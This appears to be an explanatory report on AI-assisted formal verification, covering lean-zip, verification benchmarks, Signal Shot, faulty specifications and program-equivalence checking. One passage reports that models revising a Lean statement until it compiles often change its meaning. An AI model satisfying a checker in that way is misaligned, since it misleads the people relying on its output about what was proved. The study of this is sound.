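The caller must guarantee the *precondition* in the `requires` line, that the list is in ascending order. The function must guarantee the *postcondition* in the `ensures` line, that the answer is true exactly when x is in the list. These two lines are the specification. The `invariant` lines belong to the proof. A *loop invariant* is a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that x is not at any position before lo or from hi onwards.

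From these lines, Dafny works out what it has to prove:

1. The invariant holds at the start. The search has not ruled out any positions yet, so there is nothing to check.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. If a[mid] is less than x, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted. The program can therefore rule out mid and all earlier positions. The other case is similar.
3. The program never reads outside the list, because mid is at least lo and less than hi.
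4. If the loop ends without finding x, then lo = hi, so the invariant rules out every position and "false" is the right answer.
5. The loop always ends, because hi − lo shrinks on every pass.

If the programmer writes `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1`, the first four statements still hold, but the fifth fails. Searching for 5 in a list that contains only 3 leaves `lo` at 0 forever. Without the precondition, the second statement fails. When the program searches for 3 in the unsorted list (3, 1, 2), it compares 3 with 1 and then 2, and wrongly answers "false".

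Dafny passes each statement to an *SMT solver*, which extends a SAT solver with rules for arithmetic, lists and other data. The solver looks for values that would make the statement false. If it proves that none exist, the statement is true. Verus does the same for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Rust's integers have a fixed size, so Verus also requires a proof that lo + hi does not overflow. Java's standard binary search had this overflow bug for years, but it appeared only in lists of more than about a billion entries.

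In Lean, the program is a function, the specification is a theorem about it, and the kernel checks an explicit proof. Writing that proof usually takes more work than adding invariants for a solver. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that Lean's approach suits AI better, because Lean shows what remains to be proved after each step, while a solver may report only success or failure. He adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes. Users of Dafny and Verus also have to trust the solver, which is much larger than Lean's kernel.

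### What the proof of lean-zip covers

The C library zlib compresses data in countless programs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, had Claude convert it to Lean with minimal guidance and no special training in theorem proving. De Moura describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format.
2. The new version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated key properties as theorems and proved them.
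4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the first. This step was still under way in February.

The Lean text of the main theorem about the result, lean-zip, appears in de Moura's essay. In ordinary notation, it is:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for every level and all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes

Compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. The size limit comes from the proof, not from the compression format. Claude gave the program a counter that limits how many steps it can take, and proved that the counter was large enough for data below this size. De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed the limit.

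This theorem alone does not show that the output is smaller than the input, since two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't show that other programs can read lean-zip's output. The main evidence for that is the test suite. And the theorem covers decompression only of data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

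### Two faults outside the proof

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes using a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip in spring 2026. kirancodes first removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the C library, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files based on known attacks on zlib.

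In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Memory errors, such as reading or writing past the end of a block of memory, have caused security holes in C versions of zlib for decades. The theorem about compression does little to explain their absence, because it is not about memory. Lean prevents most of these errors even in programs without proofs.

The agent did find a way to crash the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could make the program run out of memory. The standard unzip program checks the size first. The specification had this gap because nobody had stated or proved any theorem about the archive code.

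The second fault was a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. It was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. Computers store these sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more. A 156-byte archive could trigger this fault too. The runtime is part of the trusted base, because proofs about Lean programs assume that it works. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the fault, and a fix was awaiting approval when the blogger wrote.

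If lean-zip had compared the claimed size with the size of the archive, neither attack would have worked through its archive code. A theorem requiring that check could therefore have protected lean-zip from both attacks, but other Lean programs would still have been using a faulty runtime.

The documentation for kim-em's *lean-zip* lists two more weaknesses that the theorem doesn't cover. While lean-zip extracts an archive, another user of the same computer could replace a folder with a link and redirect the files elsewhere. When lean-zip decompresses a stream piece by piece, it sets no limit on the total output, so a small malicious file could expand until it fills the disk.

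### How well AI systems do on benchmarks

*Vericoding* means having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They tested nine models on tasks that had passed quality checks, usually allowing five attempts. The Lean results below leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications.

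| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The figures people usually quote, 82%, 44% and 27%, are from the last column, so no single model achieved them. The tasks also differed somewhat between languages. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because of its fixed-size integers, and that models did poorly in Lean because their training had focused on mathematics rather than programs.

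People wrote some of the specifications, and language models produced many others from programming exercises, software documentation or specifications in another language. In a sample of solved tasks, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

Scores on *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, rose quickly in 2026. The best model that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 15.3% of the tasks. In August 2026, *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues) reported 77.2%. Its agents could use up to $30 and three hours on each task, so part of the gain came from spending more time and money.

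Li and colleagues had the AI plan the program and the proof together, because programs that do the same job can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove correct. To find the largest number in a list, for instance, a program can compare the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same steps. A program that goes through the list keeping a running maximum is shorter, but its proof needs an extra result about every possible starting value. Planning both together solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler approaches.

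The team also stated in words how fast each program should be or which method it should use, because the formal specifications did not cover speed and the AI could have met some of them with programs too slow to use. For example, a program that checks every number in turn meets the specification for binary search given above and is easier to prove correct. But on a sorted list of a million numbers, it may need a million steps, compared with about 20 for binary search.

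In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported near-perfect scores on several benchmarks with a system built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The system worked on fixed statements about existing programs, which is easier than also writing the program. The paper counted a task as resolved if the system proved or disproved the statement. The table shows the latest results for both kinds of task, with and without writing the program.

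| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the specifications | AI writes program and proof | AI proves or refutes a fixed statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | Researchers | 77.2% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | Researchers | 48.1% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | Researchers | 59 of 161 | 113 of the 143 that ran in a newer Lean version |
| NTP4VC | 600 | Existing verification projects | – | 99.5% |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 | Li and colleagues, from open-source libraries | 22.2% | – |
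| AEGIS | Sample of 2,000 | An AI agent | – | 52.7% |

CLEVER is unusual because the AI must also write the specification from a description in words and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. In the original tests, models completed only one of the 161 tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) raised that to 59 with newer models in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. They also found that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. When any reasonable reading of the description counted as a correct specification, the best system succeeded on 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible. One of the impossible tasks involves listing numbers in a Collatz sequence, and proving that the program always finishes would settle the unsolved Collatz conjecture.

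Lean4Commit0 and AEGIS come closest to ordinary software, and each has the lowest score in its column. Lean4Commit0 models the main functions of 108 real libraries, and its specifications often involve several functions. For example, if a user stores a setting and then overrides it with a higher-priority value, looking up the setting must return the new value. Li and colleagues used models from earlier in 2026, so current models may do better.

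For AEGIS, an AI wrote solutions to programming exercises in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. Of 2,356 programs attempted, 2,045 passed their tests and gave the same outputs in both languages. Ganguly and colleagues then gave their system up to 30 minutes to prove each statement about these programs. It proved 84.1% of the statements about special cases but only 31.0% of those that set out a function's full contract. It neither proved nor refuted the rest, so some of them may be false.

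### Signal and other large projects

More than 100 million people use the encrypted messaging service Signal. In April 2026, its developers announced Signal Shot with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO. The project aims to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) lists Aeneas, Lean's mathematics libraries, automated proof tools and AI among the project's components. The verification companies Cryspen (*Software Verification in Lean*, 2026) and Runtime Verification (*From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*) have said they plan to take part.

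A *protocol* is the rules that two phones follow to agree on keys and exchange messages. Researchers have been verifying models of Signal's protocol for a decade. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) reports a new analysis against an attacker who can interfere with the messages, and mentions a similar one from 2016. But even if the protocol is secure, a mistake in the code that phones run can expose messages.

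Some of Signal's code already has proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes a library for key exchange that resists quantum computers. Cryspen proved that the library computes the right results, never stops with an unexpected error, and has *secret independence*, meaning that secret data does not affect which instructions run or which memory locations they access. The company also helped Signal verify new Rust code that uses the library.

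Tegmark (2026) presents tools that link each Rust function to its Lean proof and list every unproved assumption. Such a list would make it easy to see that lean-zip's archive code had no theorems.

Even a complete proof that Signal's Rust code returns the right results would leave other important properties unproved. Aeneas translates a Rust function into a Lean function that returns the same results but doesn't model how long the Rust code takes to run. If the Rust code runs slightly longer when one bit of a secret key is 1, an attacker may be able to work out the key by timing the code. De Moura notes that ruling this out requires a more detailed model of timing and memory. Proofs of secret independence address the problem in source code, but a compiler could reintroduce it. Memory use and battery life also need separate models.

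No theorem about encryption shows that people can use an app safely. In March 2025, senior US officials used a Signal group to discuss plans for air strikes, and one of them had accidentally added a journalist to it. The encryption worked as intended, but the journalist read the messages because he was a member.

Other projects vary widely in how much they prove:

- Microsoft is using Aeneas and Lean to verify the Rust version of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. Its engineers keep changing the code to suit new hardware, so the proofs have to keep up.
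- A Google engineer proved that one array access in jxl-rs, a program for decoding images, always stays within bounds, as de Moura (2026), in another talk titled *Lean*, describes. The access skips the usual safety check to save time. The proof does not show that the program decodes images correctly.
- Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the rules by which Move, a language for blockchain programs, prevents unsafe access to data. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) say that Claude handled repairs and routine cases, while new proof strategies still needed human insight.

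### Could verified software become ordinary?

The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the effort of writing the proofs. De Moura argues that AI removes this obstacle because a model can write the proof along with the program. People would then spend their time on specifications, which are usually easier to write than fast code. Verified components would also be easier to combine. If a sorting function is proved to return its output in ascending order, a programmer can use it to prepare a list for binary search and know that the search's precondition holds. Testing the two functions separately would not guarantee this.

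There is good evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce. Claude wrote lean-zip's proofs without special training, and scores on Verina rose about fivefold in a year. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

But zlib was an unusually favourable case. De Moura acknowledges that it is simpler than a database or a distributed system, because it processes its data in sequence and follows a clear published standard. Most programs have no such standard. Li and colleagues point out that the intended behaviour of a real library is spread across its code, tests, documentation and users' habits. A commenter in todsacerdoti's discussion thread, *When AI writes the software, who verifies it?*, adds that entirely new software has no earlier version or agreed definition of "correct" to compare it with.

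Specifications also change. A shop may alter its discounts every week, and each change can invalidate the specification and its proof. AI can repair the proof, but someone still has to decide which customers should get the discount. For a medical device or a voting system, such decisions involve values as well as technical knowledge. De Moura accepts that formal specifications do not settle these questions but argues that they make the choices visible.

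These objections apply most strongly to complete specifications. A shop's prices and page layout may change constantly while some requirements stay the same: the program must not charge a customer twice for one order, show one customer another's address, or read outside an array. Developers can prove properties like these without defining everything the program should do. As proofs become easier to produce, developers are therefore likely to use them first for shared libraries with stable standards and for a few lasting requirements in other software. The low score on Lean4Commit0 suggests that proofs involving several functions were still difficult for AI in mid-2026, even when someone had already written the specification.

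## How can anyone tell that a specification says what was meant?

The matrix multiplication tensor is unusually safe to check against, because its rule is short and nobody disputes the definition of matrix multiplication. Most specifications are longer and newer, and fewer people have read them. A checker compares an answer with the specification as written, including any mistakes in it.

### Ten formulas with a missing condition

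Adding even one condition to a question about this tensor can introduce an error. Heule, Kauers and Seidl published ten SAT formulas, each describing a 23-term scheme for multiplying 3×3 matrices modulo 2 with a particular internal pattern. They expected none to have a solution, but Palladinos solved all ten in July 2026.

The patterns concern the 27 positions where the tensor has a 1. A term of a scheme *covers* one of these positions if its outer product has a 1 there. For example, a file name ending in 5-A suggests a scheme in which one term covers five positions and the other 22 terms cover one each. Each formula imposed its pattern by requiring between 77 and 81 particular coefficients to be 1, but it did not directly require any others to be 0. Modulo 2, three terms can cover the same position, because 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. A scheme could therefore include the whole pattern and also cover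 positions many more times than the pattern specifies. Palladinos's solutions cover the 27 positions between 41 and 93 times in total.

To find the solutions, Palladinos took ordinary 23-term schemes and changed coordinates until all the required coefficients appeared. Each solution satisfies the 729 Brent equations and every condition in its formula. The solutions are correct, but they answer a looser question than the researchers meant to ask. The intended question is still open. A proof that a formula had no solution would have settled both questions, because any scheme with the exact pattern would also satisfy the looser formula. Palladinos recommends that such benchmarks specify which coefficients are forbidden as well as which are required.

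### Theorems that state something else

Comparator confirms that a Lean proof matches the statement in the user's challenge file, but someone still has to get that statement right. In his post for the Xena Project, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at first glance. In slightly different notation, it is:

```
∀ (a b c n : ℕ), 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But ℕ includes 0 in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The statement is false, so nobody can prove it, and anyone who tried would probably notice the mistake. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author tries to exclude zero but types a < 0 instead of a > 0, the statement no longer applies to anything, because no natural number is less than 0, and it has a very short proof.

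A Lean file can also prove a true and interesting theorem other than the one people think it proves. Buzzard says that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the OpenAI papers differ from their Lean versions in "subtle or significant ways".

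Some statements are too long for a casual reader to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem takes a few lines to state, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. These include definitions of the 26 *sporadic* groups, which fit into none of the general families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully.

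He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof does not rule out that error. Another project needed more than 10,000 lines just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and there is no proof to test those lines.

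Definitions in a carefully reviewed library can mislead readers too. Freer (2026), in *Lean: A Different Take on Verification*, points out that Lean's library often gives an operation a default value, typically 0, where mathematicians would call it undefined. For example, the library has a theorem that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹, with no conditions on x. The square root of x (p = ½) has no derivative at x = 0, but in Lean both sides of the equation are 0 there. The theorem therefore holds, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the curve is flat at that point.

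### A wrong constant and an empty list

Lean-zip's archive code had no specification, but part of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptography library, had a wrong one. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported the error in February 2026. The two companies are rivals and were in a public dispute, but anyone can check the claim with a little arithmetic.

The error concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them. To expand a number, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before a division that drops the remainder. The specification should therefore have added 2ᵈ⁻¹, but it added 1,664, which is the right constant for compression, where the divisor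 is 3,329.

| Bits (d) | Input | Result under Cryspen's specification | Result under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Symbolic Software slightly overstates the problem when it says the two formulas disagree on every input. They do if d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but if d is 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

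The Rust program itself uses the right constant, so this mistake did not affect its results. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, because nobody can prove that correct code matches a wrong formula. According to Symbolic Software, the build was set to accept the relevant part without checking its proof, although Cryspen's documentation listed it as verified.

Cryspen's public response, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), does not address the constant, because Symbolic Software published its report later, in reply to that post. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found bugs in libcrux's verified code, but acknowledged that not all of libcrux is verified and that in nine years his team had twice found errors in the specifications of an older library, HACL\*. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists the constant among four errors in the specifications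 and proofs of Cryspen's libraries, along with nine bugs in unverified code. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

A specification can also be so weak that a useless program meets it. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions in their benchmark. Suppose a function should sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires the output to be in ascending order. It also requires that a number is in the output if and only if it is in the input and appears exactly once in the output. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because when the output is empty, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number. The mistake is easy to make because the second condition looks like a requirement to keep one copy of every number.

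The full specification for ordinary sorting does not have this gap. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) states it in Rocq by requiring the output to be a sorted rearrangement of the input, so an empty output passes only if the input is empty.

### How often AI systems get the statement wrong

In the 2025 sample by Bursuc and colleagues, about a quarter of the specifications were too weak or poorly translated. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems make such mistakes when translating mathematics into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the faithfulness of each translation that compiled, and the researchers accepted those that both judges gave at least 9 out of 10.

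| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected and found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

Human reviewers found the errors in the second row, and AI reviewers found those in the other three. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models.

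Feedback from Lean helped GPT-5.2 more than any other tool, but it also led to many wrong statements. With this feedback alone, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The number accepted rose from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but failed the judges' test rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises a statement until Lean stops reporting errors can change the statement's meaning. When the model had this feedback, 82.9% of runs with one or two steps ended in an accepted translation, compared with 11.5% of runs with 19 to 24 steps.

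The newer models made far fewer mistakes. The review found only 4 errors among the two models' 54 rejected translations, and most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. However, the last column gives only a lower limit, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training, and Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers of its own work.

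False alarms become a larger share of rejections as translations improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are bad, the judge rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 21% of its rejections are false alarms. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so 92% are false alarms.

An AI that writes a specification for existing code may simply describe what the code does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by giving them a requirement in words and a program that might not meet it. Wrong programs could still pass verification because the model had written a weak specification or had followed the program instead of the requirement. Better prompts did not fully solve the problem. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written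 by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, which is useful but leaves most of the bugs undetected.

### Reading the specification

Freer recommends that someone other than the author read a formal statement before anyone spends time proving it. The reader can skip the proof, which greatly reduces the work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved key security properties of Signal's main code library, down to the machine instructions. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. Those 26,000 lines are 0.4% of the length of the proof, but they would still fill several hundred printed pages.

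Careful readers miss errors too. Zhang and colleagues used a textbook statement that any nonempty set of real n×n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The AI's translation left out the condition that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In another case, most of the reviewers approved a translation that was false because it left out the condition a ≤ b.

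People who cannot read Lean can ask someone who hasn't seen the original statement to translate the formal version back into English, then compare the two. This should reveal a missing condition or a wrong conclusion that is visible in the formal text. It works less well when a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning. A translator who sees A⁻¹ will naturally write "the inverse of A", which matches the textbook sentence and hides the default value. An AI judge can make the same mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the faulty matrix statement 10 out of 10 when comparing it directly with the original.

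### Testing the specification

The consequences of a specification are often easier to judge than the specification itself. Freer suggests proving small theorems as sanity checks. For sorting, the author could try to prove from the specification alone that the output is as long as the input. A specification that allows an empty output would fail this test. For a theorem, the author can look for an example that satisfies all the conditions, which would not exist with the mistyped condition a < 0.

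Another useful test is to try to prove the opposite of a statement. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails this test immediately, and so does the faulty matrix statement. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, includes it in a set of automatic checks for Lean results. The test catches false statements, but not true ones that are too weak.

The writer of a specification can also state the same requirement in two ways, so that a mistake in one conflicts with the other. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language in which programmers write specifications and an AI writes the code. It shows how this repetition exposed realistic mistakes in a specification for printing whole numbers.

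Examples can reveal that a specification is too strict, because it rejects a correct output, or too weak, because it accepts a wrong one. If a function should sort a list and remove duplicates, the specification should accept (1, 3) as the result for (3, 1, 3) and reject the empty list. Checking whether 0 expands to 0 would have revealed the wrong constant in Cryspen's formula.

Software can do much of this testing. The system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) checks an AI-written Lean specification against a set of tests and has the AI repair it until all the tests pass. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an earlier method that plants small faults in a program and counts how many of the faulty versions the specification rejects. But the results depend on the choice of tests and faults. If the same AI writes the specification and the tests, it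 may misread the requirement in the same way both times.

### Comparing independent versions

If two people or AI systems formalise a requirement separately, a proof assistant can check whether each version implies the other. If the versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous.

For theorems, this comparison needs an extra rule, because any two statements that have proofs imply each other. Fermat's Last Theorem is logically equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, since each can be proved without using the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a proof of equivalence only if it used the statement it started from. They applied this test to 183 pairs of accepted translations and confirmed that 113 were equivalent. The remaining 70 may be equivalent too, but the program did not find proofs within its limits.

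Equivalent versions can also contain the same mistake, particularly if similar AI systems wrote them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one judge, Gemini, accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that the other, GPT-5.2, accepted. The researchers do not treat this agreement as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make the same errors.

### Why a proof cannot settle it

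A proof connects one formal statement to another, and what a person meant is not a formal statement. Suppose someone writes down their intention in Lean as a second statement and proves that the specification is equivalent to it. The second statement is now the specification, and nobody has proved that it matches the intention. Similarly, people trust the matrix multiplication tensor because they can compare its one-line rule with a definition they already know, and a proof can't replace that comparison.

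Sometimes no one has a complete intention to compare the specification with. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses leftpad, a small function that adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. Several people have proved that versions of it output the right number of characters, but users generally want the text to line up on the screen. One version, proved correct in Lean, adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with vowel marks, because it counts the marks as separate characters.

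A stricter specification would have to define what "lined up" means. The core Unicode standard, which covers how computers represent the world's writing systems, is 1,243 pages long, and whether text lines up also depends on the font. In many fonts, five Ms are wider than five vertical bars. Someone who asks for leftpad has probably never considered Hebrew vowel marks, so someone has to decide how leftpad should treat them before writing the stricter specification.

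## Can an existing program serve as the specification?

When the task is to translate a program into another language or make it faster, the old program defines the right output for every input, so nobody has to write a specification. For example, someone writing a new leftpad function has to decide how it should treat Hebrew vowel marks, but someone rewriting an old one only has to match what the old function does. Someone still has to compare the two programs, and some comparisons are much stronger than others.

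### Identical machine code

The strictest test compares only the compiled programs. Hobbyists use it to recreate the source code of old video games. A game cartridge contains machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor runs. *Decompilation* means writing source code that could have produced that machine code. In *matching decompilation*, the new source must compile to the same bytes as the original. The definition that Willison quotes on his weblog requires the same compiler and settings, the same registers and the same order of instructions. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* mentions Super Mario 64 and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time as games that people have matched completely.

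People match a game one function at a time. The pipeline in gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* uses an ordinary decompiler and Claude to write C code for a function. It compiles each attempt and compares the result with the original machine code. Another tool makes small changes to the C code to look for a closer match.

If the bytes are the same, the processor does the same thing, including any bugs. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the C code, or even the compiler, because the bytes being compared are the compiler's output. The comparison is almost instant, and a longer game only means more functions to compare.

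However, the check rejects many correct programs. To double a number, the Nintendo 64's processor can shift its bits one place to the left or add the number to itself. With one choice of registers, the first instruction is 00 04 10 40 in hexadecimal and the second is 00 84 10 21. Both give the same result, but C code that compiles to the second does not match a game that contains the first.

An exact automatic check suits AI agents because they can keep trying until the bytes match. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It Too Easy* (Koebler, 2026) reported in October that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing. Its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, wrote that matching a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, but that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work much faster, given guidance and code review. Encounter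 closed the site because AI had damaged the community, for example when people took unfinished human projects and had a model complete them.

A match does not guarantee good source code. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, wants code that a programmer of the time might have written, with simple structure and sensible data types, which the byte comparison can't measure. The comparison also gives no guarantee when the code is compiled for a modern computer, because a different compiler produces different bytes and there is no original to compare them with. Encounter complained that people were rushing out barely working ports of games that others were still decompiling.

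### Proving that two programs agree

A translated or optimised program is supposed to have different machine code from the original, so comparing bytes is no use. The next strongest check is a proof that both programs give the same output for every input. *Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in 1998, applies this idea to compilers. A validator compares the program before and after each compilation, so nobody has to prove that the compiler always works. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler made its changes, so an AI model can take the compiler's place.

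Alive2 is a validator for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Suppose an optimiser replaces x\*2 with x<<1, which shifts the bits of x one place to the left. Alive2 checks the change with an SMT solver, the kind of program that Dafny uses. The solver searches for a value of x for which the results differ, and proves that there is none by reasoning about the bits instead of trying all 4.3 billion 32-bit values.

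Other replacements fail because computer integers have a fixed size. In ordinary mathematics, (x\*2)/2 always equals x. But with 8-bit integers that range from 0 to 255 and wrap around, doubling 200 gives 400 − 256 = 144, and halving that gives 72. The solver would report an input such as x = 200 as a counterexample.

The language's rules matter too. In C, the result of a signed calculation that overflows is *undefined*, which means that the program may do anything at all. A correct replacement must therefore behave like the original wherever the original is defined, and it may do anything elsewhere. This makes the test one-sided:

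| Original | Replacement | Numbers that wrap around | Signed numbers in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x\*2 | x<<1 | Correct | Wrong for negative x, because C leaves that shift undefined |
| (x\*2)/2 | x | Wrong for large x | Correct, because the original is undefined whenever x\*2 overflows |
| x | (x\*2)/2 | Wrong for large x | Wrong, because the replacement can overflow and the original cannot |

Nuno Lopes and colleagues presented Alive2 in 2021, after running it on LLVM's own test programs and finding 47 new bugs. But Alive2 follows each loop for only a limited number of passes. If a rewritten loop keeps its count in an 8-bit number that wraps around, it may work on short lists and fail on long ones, and a tool that follows only eight passes will accept it. Any automatic tool needs some such restriction, because Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding whether two programs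 do the same thing.

Researchers have used such tools to check AI-written code. In 2024, Jubi Taneja and colleagues had a language model rewrite loops so that the processor handles several numbers at once. The rewritten loops ran up to 9.4 times as fast as the output of standard compilers. On a standard collection of short loops, Alive2 proved 38.2% of the rewrites correct. Some of the others may also be correct, because the solver can run out of time or memory before it finishes a proof.

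VERT, another system from 2024, translates programs into Rust. It first makes a mechanical translation that is faithful but almost unreadable, then has a language model write a readable one and compares the two. Aidan Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,394 short contest-style programs. With Anthropic's Claude 2, 54% of the readable translations passed random tests, and 42% passed a solver's check of all inputs within fixed limits. Without VERT, the figures were 31% and 1%.

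Today's models are far better at writing such code, but that does not make the solver's job easier. AI can help by writing a proof for a proof assistant to check, and such a proof can cover loops of any length. One example is the proof that con-ron follows the same algorithm as con-leche, the Lean kernel it translates. Writing such a proof takes much more work than running Alive2, and each program needs its own.

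### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The weakest check is to run the new program on a finite set of inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Most rewrites of large programs and many AI-written programs for graphics processors rely on this check. One of the largest AI ports so far shows how much it can catch.

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, where programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes, and Rust's compiler prevents most of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May, with about 64 copies of the model working at a time. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.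 Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

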